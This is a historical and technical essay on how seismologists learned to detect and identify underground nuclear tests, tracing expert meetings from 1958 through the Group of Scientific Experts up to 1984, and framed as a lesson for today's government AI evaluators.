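# From the Group of Scientific Experts to the Nuclear Test-Ban Monitoring System, and What It Suggests for AI Evaluators

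## How underground nuclear tests are detected

Between 1976 and 1996, a body of government-appointed seismologists called the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) met in Geneva to design and test a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions. They started 18 years before diplomats began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. Their design became the seismic part of a monitoring network that operates today, although the treaty has never entered into force. This history is relevant to AI evaluators because government institutes from several countries have been testing AI models together since 2024, also without a treaty that their results would support.

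The GSE's parent body was the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms-control treaties. In 1976 it was still called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The CD later negotiated the text of the CTBT, a history that *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, recounts from the perspective of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR. The CD works by consensus, so any member government can block a treaty text, an agenda or the mandate of an expert group. A technical group under the CD could therefore do only what both the United States and the Soviet Union would allow.

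The seismologists worked on underground tests because the other kinds were easier to detect. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a flash that satellites can detect, and winds carry its radioactive debris across borders. Water transmits sound so well that underwater microphones pick up explosions from far away. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, monitors can readily detect tests in the air and water, and the uncertain part of any global system is monitoring for underground tests. Rock can trap the debris and hide the flash. The explosion still shakes the ground, but earthquakes also do this many times a day.

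The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats a 2002 estimate of the difference. The treaty's network, once complete, would detect an underwater explosion with a yield of one ton. (Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, expressed as the weight of chemical explosive that would release as much; the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons.) The threshold for detecting an underground explosion was 10 to 100 tons if nobody tried to hide the test, and confirming that an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already barred its members from testing in the air, under water and in space, and every known test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has taken place underground.

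### Seismic waves

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond. The energy turns the surrounding rock to gas at about a million degrees and sends out a shock wave that crushes the rock farther out. The shock wave weakens with distance until the rock it compresses simply springs back, and from there it travels as a seismic wave. Seismic waves take several forms that travel at different speeds, so a distant instrument records one explosion as a series of arrivals.

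The P wave ("primary") arrives first. It is in effect a sound wave in rock. Each particle moves back and forth along the direction of travel, and the wave passes through both solids and liquids. The S wave ("secondary") shakes the rock at right angles to its path, travels at about 60 per cent of the speed of the P wave, and cannot pass through liquids. Both are body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the outside of the planet at about 3 kilometres a second and arrive last. They are usually the largest waves on the record of a distant earthquake, but they arrive too late to obscure the P wave.

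The Lg wave is also important in test monitoring. It consists of shear energy trapped in the continental crust. Waves that strike the base of the crust at a shallow angle reflect completely, so they bounce between the base and the surface as they travel. Lg is typically the largest wave on the record within about 2,000 kilometres of an explosion. In old, stable continental regions, observers have detected it as far as 5,000 kilometres away, according to Ringdal and Fyen (1988), in *Comparative analysis of NORSAR and Grafenberg Lg magnitudes for Shagan River explosions*. Lg dies out within a short distance under an ocean because the crust there is too thin.

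Seismologists call waves recorded within about 2,000 kilometres "regional" and those from farther off "teleseismic". Teleseismic body waves travel through the deep interior and lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres, which is why the United States could monitor Soviet test sites from outside Soviet territory. Regional waves are stronger and contain higher frequencies, so they reveal smaller explosions. They are also harder to interpret, because they travel through the crust and the top of the mantle, the most irregular part of the Earth.

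### Arrays and location

A seismometer is a heavy mass on a spring inside a frame that stands on the ground. When the ground moves, the frame moves with it and the mass lags behind, and electronics magnify the difference between their movements. Instruments of the 1980s could already register movements about as small as the spacing between atoms, so background noise, rather than sensitivity, limited what they could detect. Wind, surf and traffic keep the ground trembling all the time, and a weak signal disappears in this noise.

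Seismologists recover a signal from the noise with an array, a cluster of seismometers whose records they combine. NORESS, which the United States and Norway installed north of Oslo in 1984, had 25 sensors in four concentric rings, the widest 3 kilometres across. If a wave's direction and speed are known, geometry gives the delay at each sensor. An Lg wave, travelling at 3.5 kilometres a second, takes about 0.9 seconds to cross the array. The analyst shifts each record back by its delay and averages them. The signal lines up and keeps its size, while the noise differs from sensor to sensor and mostly cancels. If the noise at the 25 sensors were unrelated, averaging would divide it by the square root of the number of records, cutting it to a fifth.

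This averaged record is called the array's beam. The analyst can point the beam elsewhere by trying other sets of delays, and the set that makes the signal clearest shows where the wave came from. On 11 July 1985 the NORESS beam showed a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion 3,800 kilometres away in Kazakhstan, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. But an array costs more than a single station, needs more land, and produces far more data to send and store.

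In this field, a network has "detected" an event only when enough stations have recorded it for analysts to work out where and when it happened. A blip above the noise at one station counts only as a signal. A good station may record hundreds of signals in a day, many from nearby sources, so analysts or software must first sort out which signals at different stations belong to the same event.

Location then rests on arrival times. The simplest version resembles judging the distance of a storm by the gap between lightning and thunder. If P travels at speed *v* and S at 0.6*v*, then over a distance *d* the S wave falls behind by

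*d*/(0.6*v*) − *d*/*v* ≈ 0.67 *d*/*v*

If *v* is 8 kilometres a second, a gap of 50 seconds puts the event 600 kilometres from the station. The event lies somewhere on a circle of that radius around the station, and the circles around three stations cross at one point, which is the event's location.

Routine location relies mainly on P waves, whose arrivals analysts can time most precisely. The calculation has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin), so it needs at least four measurements, usually P arrival times at four stations. A computer starts from a guess, works out when the wave should have reached each station, compares these times with the observed ones and adjusts the guess to reduce the differences, repeating this until the differences stop shrinking. The result is an ellipse, usually drawn to have a 95 per cent probability of containing the event. Its size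 depends partly on how precisely analysts can time the signals and partly on how well they know the speed of waves through the rock between the event and the stations. They can improve their estimates of wave speed in a region by calibrating them against past events whose locations they know exactly.

The size of the ellipse matters because, if the CTBT enters into force, inspectors will be able to search at most 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. If the ellipse were larger than that, they would be unsure which part of it to search.

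### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Identification means deciding what kind of event took place, and it needs a measure of size. Body-wave magnitude, *mb*, comes from the first few seconds of the P wave:

*mb* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *B*(*d*, *h*)

Here *A* is the largest vertical movement of the ground, *T* is the period of the wave, and *B* corrects for the distance *d* and the depth *h* of the event. A signal ten times weaker scores one unit lower on this scale. Surface-wave magnitude, *Ms*, is a similar measure for surface waves.

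Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates, from a fit to ten years of data, that the number of earthquakes worldwide each year at or above a given magnitude (*mb*) is 10 to the power (7.47 − 0.9 *mb*). That gives about 7,500 a year above magnitude 4 and 59,000 above magnitude 3. A monitor who wants to catch small tests must first rule out all of these earthquakes.

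Analysts can quickly rule out most seismic events as nuclear tests from their position and depth. Hardly anyone has drilled deeper than 10 kilometres, and the deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were about 2.5 kilometres down, so an event that can be confidently placed below 15 kilometres is an earthquake. Analysts can work out the depth from P waves that travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and reach the station after the direct wave; the longer the delay, the deeper the source. An event under the ocean floor is also an earthquake if it sends no explosion sound through the water. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that position and depth alone were enough to rule out more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union. Depth can identify small earthquakes as well as large ones, provided enough stations record them clearly.

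For a shallow event on land, analysts have to look at how the source moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides from a small cavity, which produces mainly P waves of short wavelength. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces mostly S waves. Because a fault is much larger than a cavity, an earthquake also puts more energy into long wavelengths, which show up as surface waves. A shallow earthquake therefore has a higher *Ms* than an explosion with the same *mb*. On a plot of *Ms* against *mb*, earthquakes and explosions form two separate groups.

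In 1988 this was the most robust method available for shallow events, though a few explosions in Nevada fell between the earthquake and explosion groups. Below about magnitude 4.5 it also lacked data, because distant stations often could not detect an explosion's surface waves above the noise.

Analysts can get around this problem by using regional stations to compare the P and S waves of small events directly at high frequencies, where explosions have relatively strong P and weak S. The National Research Council gives an example from near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. In August 1997 a magnitude 3.5 event in the nearby Kara Sea led the American press to report a possible Russian test. The event's ratio of P to S at 6 to 8 hertz falls clearly among those of earthquakes in the region and well away from those of five past nuclear tests. Five explosions at one site make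 a small sample, but measurements at other stations agreed. The method works less well where the rock weakens S waves strongly, as in parts of the Middle East, because an earthquake can then look more like an explosion. Analysts there must first calibrate the method using earthquakes from the region.

In theory, an explosion should produce almost none of the sideways-shaking surface waves known as Love waves, because it exerts only pressure. Some seismologists proposed using this to tell explosions from earthquakes, but in the early 1960s several explosions produced strong Love waves. After that, seismologists gave little weight to a method derived from theory alone until someone had tried it on records of real explosions and earthquakes.

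None of these methods separates a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, and mines and quarries set off many chemical explosions. In the early 1990s some people feared that these industrial blasts would swamp any monitoring system. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) compared the signals from several hundred blasts of known size with those the same charges could have produced under ideal conditions. Ordinary mining and construction blasts were 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker, mainly because engineers fire a large blast as a long series of small charges with short delays between them. Seismic networks therefore detect only about a hundredth as many blasts as the charge sizes alone would suggest. If a detected blast remains doubtful, proof has to come from radioactive traces or an inspection.

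### From magnitude to yield

To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists fit a line to explosions of known size. For old, stable rock the usual relation is

*mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

with the yield *Y* in kilotons. Khalturin and colleagues credit it to a 1992 paper by Ringdal and others on the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It holds for an explosion in close contact with hard rock; in the younger, hotter rock of Nevada the same yield gives a magnitude about half a unit lower. Ten kilotons come out at *mb* 5.2 and 1 kiloton at 4.45.

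The formula gives a magnitude of 3.7 for a 0.1-kiloton test, which is probably too high. Its slope of 0.75 reflects the practice of burying larger tests deeper to contain the debris, which weakens the signal somewhat. Extending the same line to very small tests assumes they are buried at shallower depths than a tester trying to contain the debris would risk. The National Research Council therefore uses a slope of 1.0 below magnitude 4, which gives about 3.45 for 0.1 kilotons.

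When seismologists use this relation to estimate yield from magnitude, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. If the magnitude is 0.2 units too high, the estimated yield is 1.8 times the true yield. Seismologists are still refining such relations. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derives a new one from explosions that the Soviet Union set off for civil purposes, excluding those in cavities and those that dug craters.

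The shots in cavities do not belong on the same line because of decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground chamber so that it sends weaker waves into the rock. In a normal test, the explosion crushes and melts the rock around it. In a big enough chamber, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex and spring back without permanent damage. The explosion is then fully decoupled, and a larger chamber would not weaken the waves further. For a 1-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of one kilometre, the chamber would need a radius of about 25 metres.

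Theorists proposed in 1959 that setting off a nuclear device in an underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal, but the evidence for how well this works is thin. The standard figure comes from one American test, Sterling, which in 1966 detonated a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The National Research Council reports that the signal was 72 times weaker, give or take 8, than a normal shot would have produced. People have used a round factor of 70 ever since.

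Since magnitude is a logarithm, dividing the signal by 70 means subtracting log₁₀ 70, or 1.85. A fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion therefore drops from *mb* 4.45 to about 2.6. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives almost the same values for salt, 4.46 and 2.61. An easy mistake is to divide the yield by 70 instead of the signal. That gives a yield of about 14 tons, which the formula with the 0.75 slope converts to a magnitude of 3.1. This is half a unit too high because the formula assumes a 14-ton shot would be much nearer the surface than the chamber is.

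By the earthquake count given earlier, about 2,900 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4.45 and about 135,000 reach 2.6, so monitors must distinguish the muffled test from about 45 times as many earthquakes. Experts have disagreed for decades about whether a government could dig the chamber and use it unnoticed. The muffling is also weaker at high frequencies. For a 1-kiloton shot, the factor of 70 holds at low frequencies but falls to about 30 at 15 hertz and 10 at 25 hertz. Waves of such high frequency are strong enough to record only at stations fairly close to the test.

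## Expert meetings before the standing group, 1958–1975

Governments first asked seismologists whether they could monitor a test ban in 1958, when only one nuclear explosion had been fully contained underground. This was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test that the United States fired in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Fallout from tests in the air had alarmed the public and delayed the testers, who in 1956 waited up to three weeks at a time for a wind that would carry the debris in an acceptable direction.

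The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that no seismometer more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. The new figure somewhat overstated the range at which the test could be identified. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record for that day contains many other signals of about the same size. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's, so an analyst in Alaska who did not already know the time of the explosion could hardly have picked it out.

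### The Conference of Experts

The United States wanted a working control system before it would agree to stop testing, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet to study detection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted in May. Soviet officials saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant it to establish whether a treaty was feasible.

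The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and held 30 sessions in seven weeks. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met counterparts from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, notes that the US government had balanced its three delegates politically, with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side, which also included a senior diplomat.

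The experts soon agreed about tests in the air and the oceans. For underground tests, the only method they accepted for telling an explosion from an earthquake was to check the direction of the first movement in the P wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground at every distant station should move up first, whereas an earthquake should make it move down first at some stations. The Western experts pointed out that anyone could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in the seismometer, and refused to rely on stations that the suspected country ran alone.

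The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and thought that existing earthquake stations could cover the rest. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations if five stations had to detect the first motion. Fedorov called that number unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested a network of intermediate size, and the conference recommended a plan based on his.

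Accounts of the plan give different totals for the number of posts because some leave out the ships. Richards and Zavales count 160 to 170 posts on land, each with a small array of about ten seismometers, and list ten ships separately. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a newspaper dispatch of August 1958, gives a total of 170 to 180, including the ships.

Penney expected this network to identify 90 per cent of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. The unidentified tenth at 5 kilotons would have to be inspected, which Soviet experts estimated would mean 20 events a year and the Americans 100. The conference reported both numbers as a range, in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The conference could not settle who would order the inspections.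 The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

Even so, scientists from eight governments had jointly declared a control system technically feasible. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October.

### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, before the diplomats met, the United States conducted another test series, Hardtack II, in Nevada. Barth counts seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight, and judge that only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave data good enough to check the Geneva plan.

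On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart what US seismologists had concluded from these records. Explosions of a given yield produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes resembled them. Noise also obscured the first motion more often than expected. The Geneva network would therefore reach its 90 per cent standard at about 20 kilotons instead of 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, whereas the conference had estimated 20 to 100.

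The theory of decoupling appeared at almost the same time. Albert Latter, Richard's brother, and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off an explosion in an underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one of 1 kiloton. In 1959, seven years before the Sterling test, nobody had measurements from a nuclear explosion to test the theory.

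Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent seismologists to a second technical meeting in November 1959. It went badly. The Soviet experts objected that the American seismometers were not the model specified in 1958. They also wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the upper mantle makes P waves unusually weak. This was reasonable, since including such stations lowers the average magnitude. The Americans replied that one should use all the data, and their statistician, John Tukey, said that other statisticians would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar.

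The two delegations ended up with different lines through the same few explosions. With *M* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, they were

*M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y* (American)

*M* = 4.2 + 0.67 log₁₀ *Y* (Soviet)

The lines are only 0.12 units apart at 20 kilotons, about the size of Blanca, but 0.55 apart at 1 kiloton. Most of the political dispute came from the difference at low yields. The American line implied that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1-kiloton test. The Soviet experts put the number at 7,400 and later at 3,000.

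Both sides were wrong. A relation that seismologists published for the Nevada site in 1981, after many more tests, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for 1 kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. More importantly, Nevada was the wrong place to measure, because the same yield at the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, a stronger signal than even the Soviet delegation had claimed. Few earthquakes reach that magnitude, so the Soviet figure of 3,000 was nearly correct, though for a reason nobody at the talks knew.

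A hint had come in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported waves as strong as those of a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter said, in effect, that he did not accept the report because the Soviets had given "no confirmatory details" and he had no recordings of his own to check it against. Richards and Zavales now consider the report about right.

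The experts disagreed partly because they had so little data. With one explosion to go on in 1958 and a handful in 1959, honest experts could reach quite different conclusions, and they tended to reach the ones that suited their governments. Barth found that every scientist's position at the 1959 meeting matched his nationality, but he found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction to the Americans to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, presented the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban.

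The pessimistic revision that undid the agreement also proved unreliable. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number was about zero. He had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, well over twice the modern count, and had underestimated both the network and the strength of the signals. The diplomats could not know whether the next few measurements would raise or lower the estimate, and they had no permanent group of scientists to tell them.

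### Berkner and Vela Uniform

The White House responded to the new data by appointing a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, which reported early in 1959. The panel thought the Geneva network could recover much of its lost capability if each array had 100 seismometers instead of ten. It was less pessimistic than Latter about cavities, guessing that one could reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold. Its main conclusion was that seismology was too underdeveloped for the job. Seismologists worked at a few dozen institutions, mostly with paper records that outsiders rarely saw, and American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel proposed about $18 million a year for research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year over two years for experimental explosions.

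The Department of Defense started the programme in September 1959 through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The seismic part was called Vela Uniform. Federal spending on seismological research rose from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the total spent on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not adjusted for inflation and including the cost of building and running large arrays.

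Some of the money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. All the stations recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format, so seismologists could for the first time compare records from around the world without working out how each instrument behaved. The network's earthquake data helped establish the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Barth describes how the money turned a small academic discipline into a large enterprise of universities, companies and the military. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to host countries as basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose.

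Vela Uniform soon corrected some of the numbers from 1959. American estimates of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union had rested on records from two years, 1932 and 1936. With better data, the estimated number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.75 and above fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the number of magnitude 4 and above fell from 600 a year to 170.

But some results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3-kiloton device, in New Mexico salt. Its signals were larger than those of the 5-kiloton Logan, which was good news for monitors and the first clear sign to the Americans that the relation between magnitude and yield varied from region to region. Wave speeds varied too. Analysts who ignored this variation put Gnome at a depth of 130 kilometres instead of about 350 metres, and would have classified it as an earthquake. Their estimated position was so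 inaccurate that the 200 square kilometres the Soviet Union had proposed to open to inspectors would not have included the actual site. In 1961 nobody had the calibration data to correct such errors for most of the Soviet Union.

Decoupling was also proving hard to do. The programme planned to make a cavity for a 100-ton nuclear shot in a year, for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

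### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold in March, on condition that everyone also stopped smaller tests for the time being. American experts believed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, so the Soviet Union had agreed to a much tighter limit on itself than either side realised.

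The remaining dispute was over on-site inspections. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. Vela results allowed the United States to ask for fewer, and in August 1962 it and Britain proposed a draft comprehensive treaty with fewer inspections and monitoring stations that each country would staff itself. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that the estimate of unidentified events in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75 had fallen from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. The earlier request for 12 to 20 inspections would now have covered nearly all of them.

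By then, however, the Americans had dropped the magnitude threshold to make the ban comprehensive, which brought smaller events back in and raised the number of unidentified ones to between 50 and 75. According to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), American and British experts concluded in March 1962 that existing Western stations detected about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union, while the Geneva network would detect about 1,000. Without a reliable way to identify these events, a more sensitive network would have given the diplomats more of them to dispute.

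Comparing surface waves with body waves later solved much of this problem, but a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions established the difference between the two only in 1963, too late to help the negotiations. By early that year the Americans had reduced their demand to between eight and ten inspections, and the Soviets were offering two or three. The two sides also discussed sealed automatic stations on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept three. Private talks broke down on 31 January. President Kennedy doubted in any case that two-thirds of the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban, and Romney testified in March that decoupling could weaken signals 200-fold.

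In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American delegation that went to Moscow tried once more for a comprehensive treaty. It asked for Frank Press, its only seismologist, to meet Soviet colleagues, but was told they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. A few days later the negotiators settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which contains no verification provisions and left each side to monitor the other with its own instruments.

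It is debatable how much seismology was to blame. Richards and Zavales show that by the late 1960s monitors had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have worked down to magnitude 3, rather than the 4 expected at the time. Better estimates in 1959 would have left both sides with far fewer events to inspect and might have made the negotiations much easier. They would not have removed the Soviet objection to foreign inspectors or the opposition in the Senate. In the three decades after the treaty, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, which gave seismologists the measurements that the experts of 1958 had lacked.

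### From national arrays to the 1973 meeting

The United States put much of its later effort into very large arrays. Norway's geology favours recording Soviet tests, and in June 1968 the two governments agreed to build an array there at ARPA's expense. The NORSAR array had 22 clusters of seismometers spread over an area 110 kilometres across, according to Ringdal and colleagues. In 1970 Norway set up an institute, also called NORSAR, to run it. Because the array depended on ARPA's research budget, it could change with the agency's priorities. In April 1976 ARPA announced that it would cut the array back because it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations.

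In August 1962, Alva Myrdal had proposed an international alternative: a monitoring system built from existing seismological stations. Myrdal, the Swedish delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a forerunner of the CD, reported that about 800 stations were operating and that many exchanged data routinely. Using them would be cheaper than building a new network, and she doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers at stations that only policed a treaty.

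In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a study of seismic monitoring by specialists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. According to the summary in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the study found that seismologists could detect tests of 10 kilotons or more anywhere, and tests between 1 and 10 kilotons in most regions. They had difficulty detecting tests below 1 kiloton, especially if the tester set off the device in a cavity. The study envisaged 50 to 100 high-quality stations, whereas the Americans in Geneva had asked for 650 in 1958. Whitham (1971) found that a selected 46 stations would detect P waves practically as well as all 199 available in principle.

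By the early 1970s the scientists had a fairly good idea of what a network should look like, but they still didn't have one. Experts met again in Geneva on 10 July 1973, under the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. Console, who attended for Italy, lists seven working papers from five countries. Sweden reviewed its recent research, Japan compared earthquakes and explosions recorded at one observatory, and the United States commented on an earlier Japanese paper about magnitudes. The meeting did not assign anyone to combine these national contributions into a design.

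Two young researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the meetings convinced that more of them would produce nothing concrete. They wanted the same experts to keep working together under the disarmament committee, with a mandate from governments and a consistent agenda.

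## The Group of Scientific Experts and its first global test, 1976–1984

Sweden brought the two researchers' idea to the CD in a pair of papers dated 26 March 1976. One of them mapped existing stations that could serve as a monitoring network, which gave the delegates something specific to discuss. Within a month Norway, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States had submitted papers too, mostly on how to record explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes. Sweden then drafted terms of reference for a standing group, and on 22 July the CD agreed to set up the GSE.

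The group's official name referred to "co-operative measures to detect and to identify seismic events" and did not mention nuclear tests. According to Console, the CD asked the experts to specify a monitoring system by selecting a worldwide network from existing and planned stations, working out how to get the data to data centres in good time, and describing the equipment, procedures and costs of the centres at both ends.

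Any CD member could send experts, and other states could join by invitation. Experts from 21 member states and six invited states attended at least one of the first four sessions. They came from the United States and several of its NATO allies, from the Soviet Union and all six of its Warsaw Pact allies, and from countries outside both blocs, such as India, Egypt and Sweden. The Soviet Union seems to have hesitated at first. Romania is the only Warsaw Pact country marked on Console's list as present at the group's first meeting, in August 1976.

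The experts chose Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman. He led the group until his death in November 1982, and in February 1983 they unanimously elected Ola Dahlman to succeed him. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was the scientific secretary and compiled the reports. He held the post for all 20 years, even though Norway was only an invited state.

The GSE had an official mandate, though people often call it informal. Governments appointed its members, the CD set its tasks, and it reported to the CD after every session. The work that the experts and their institutes did between sessions was informal.

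### How the experts worked

*Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), which Canada's expert wrote for his government and marked confidential, is the best record of an early session. Each chapter of the group's first report had a convenor, an expert who drafted it from papers the others had sent in. The experts spent the first week of the session arguing over these drafts in working meetings. In the second week they approved the agreed text in a formal plenary, usually with little further discussion. The chapter on data centres needed four drafts in one week.

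Everything in the main text of a report required consensus. Basham expected the result to contain no dissenting views and nothing that would surprise a seismologist. He was tempted to say that the most important thing was the "visibility" of two dozen seismologists from east, west and non-aligned states agreeing on anything. The group later allowed for disagreement by putting national studies in appendices, which reflected each country's own views and did not need consensus.

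At its tenth session the GSE divided the work among five study groups, which covered stations, Level I data, the transmission of Level I data, Level II data, and data centres. Each had a convenor and a co-convenor, and three of the five pairs consisted of a Western expert and one from the Warsaw Pact. For example, a Canadian and an East German ran the group on stations. By March 1984 members had submitted more than 200 working papers under the mandate then in force, according to the GSE's third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984).

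Most of the GSE's work took place in the experts' home countries. The group met for about four weeks a year, but hundreds of people in many countries built stations and data facilities to try out its proposals, as Dahlman recalled in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). Their governments paid for this work. In 1977 the draft chapter on costs suggested that each station might need up to three full-time seismologists. Basham objected that Canada, with many widely spaced stations, would do much of the extra work at one central office, and he advised his government to start planning the funding.

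The experts also met outside Geneva, where they could look at working equipment. A 1978 workshop in Tokyo included a visit to the Matsushiro observatory, and one in Erlangen in 1980 included a trip to West Germany's Gräfenberg array. In 1985, after the NORESS array opened, NORSAR invited the whole CD to Norway. Ringdal and colleagues report that 84 people from 41 countries came, so the diplomats saw the technology their experts had been describing.

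The CD extended the group's work in stages. In May 1978, after the first report, it asked only for a study of the scientific principles of a possible test of the network. In August 1979 it asked for detailed instructions for such a test and for further technical development of the system. This third mandate had no fixed end and was still in force in 1986. Dahlman thinks the long mandate, and having only two chairmen in 20 years, kept the work consistent. He was one of those chairmen, but the history of the expert meetings of 1958, 1959 and 1973 supports his view, since none of them left anyone in charge of continuing the work.

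### What the group could not discuss

The GSE could not negotiate a treaty or judge whether a country had broken one. Its system would supply data, and each government would draw its own conclusions. Basham notes that the experts never formally discussed how governments would use the data for verification, because this was outside their terms of reference. Sweden and Japan had suggested international committees to deal with suspected violations, so he privately asked their experts how these would work, but got no clear answer. The Japanese foreign ministry had apparently proposed its committee without consulting Shigeji Suyehiro, who represented Japan in the group.

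The limits affected even the wording. The Soviet delegate objected to the term "national centres" for the bodies that would exchange data, and wanted only parties to the treaty to have official contact with an international centre. The British convenor replied that nobody could know what being a party meant until there was a treaty text. They settled on "government-authorised centres", with a clause placing each centre under its own state's complete control.

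Dahlman cut his appendix on yield more heavily. An early draft had a section on how the relation between magnitude and yield differed between the American and Soviet test sites, the difference that had misled both sides in 1959. By the summer of 1977 he had removed that section, along with all the figures and tables. Basham learned privately that the Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun separate talks on a comprehensive test ban.

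The real bargaining, including over monitoring stations on Soviet soil, took place in those three-way talks. The GSE had no part in them, and they ended in 1980 without a treaty. In April 1982 the CD (called the Committee on Disarmament from 1979 to 1984) set up a working group on a test ban, but only to discuss specific issues "in the first instance", according to its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1982). In 1984 the CD could not agree on a mandate for any body on the subject.

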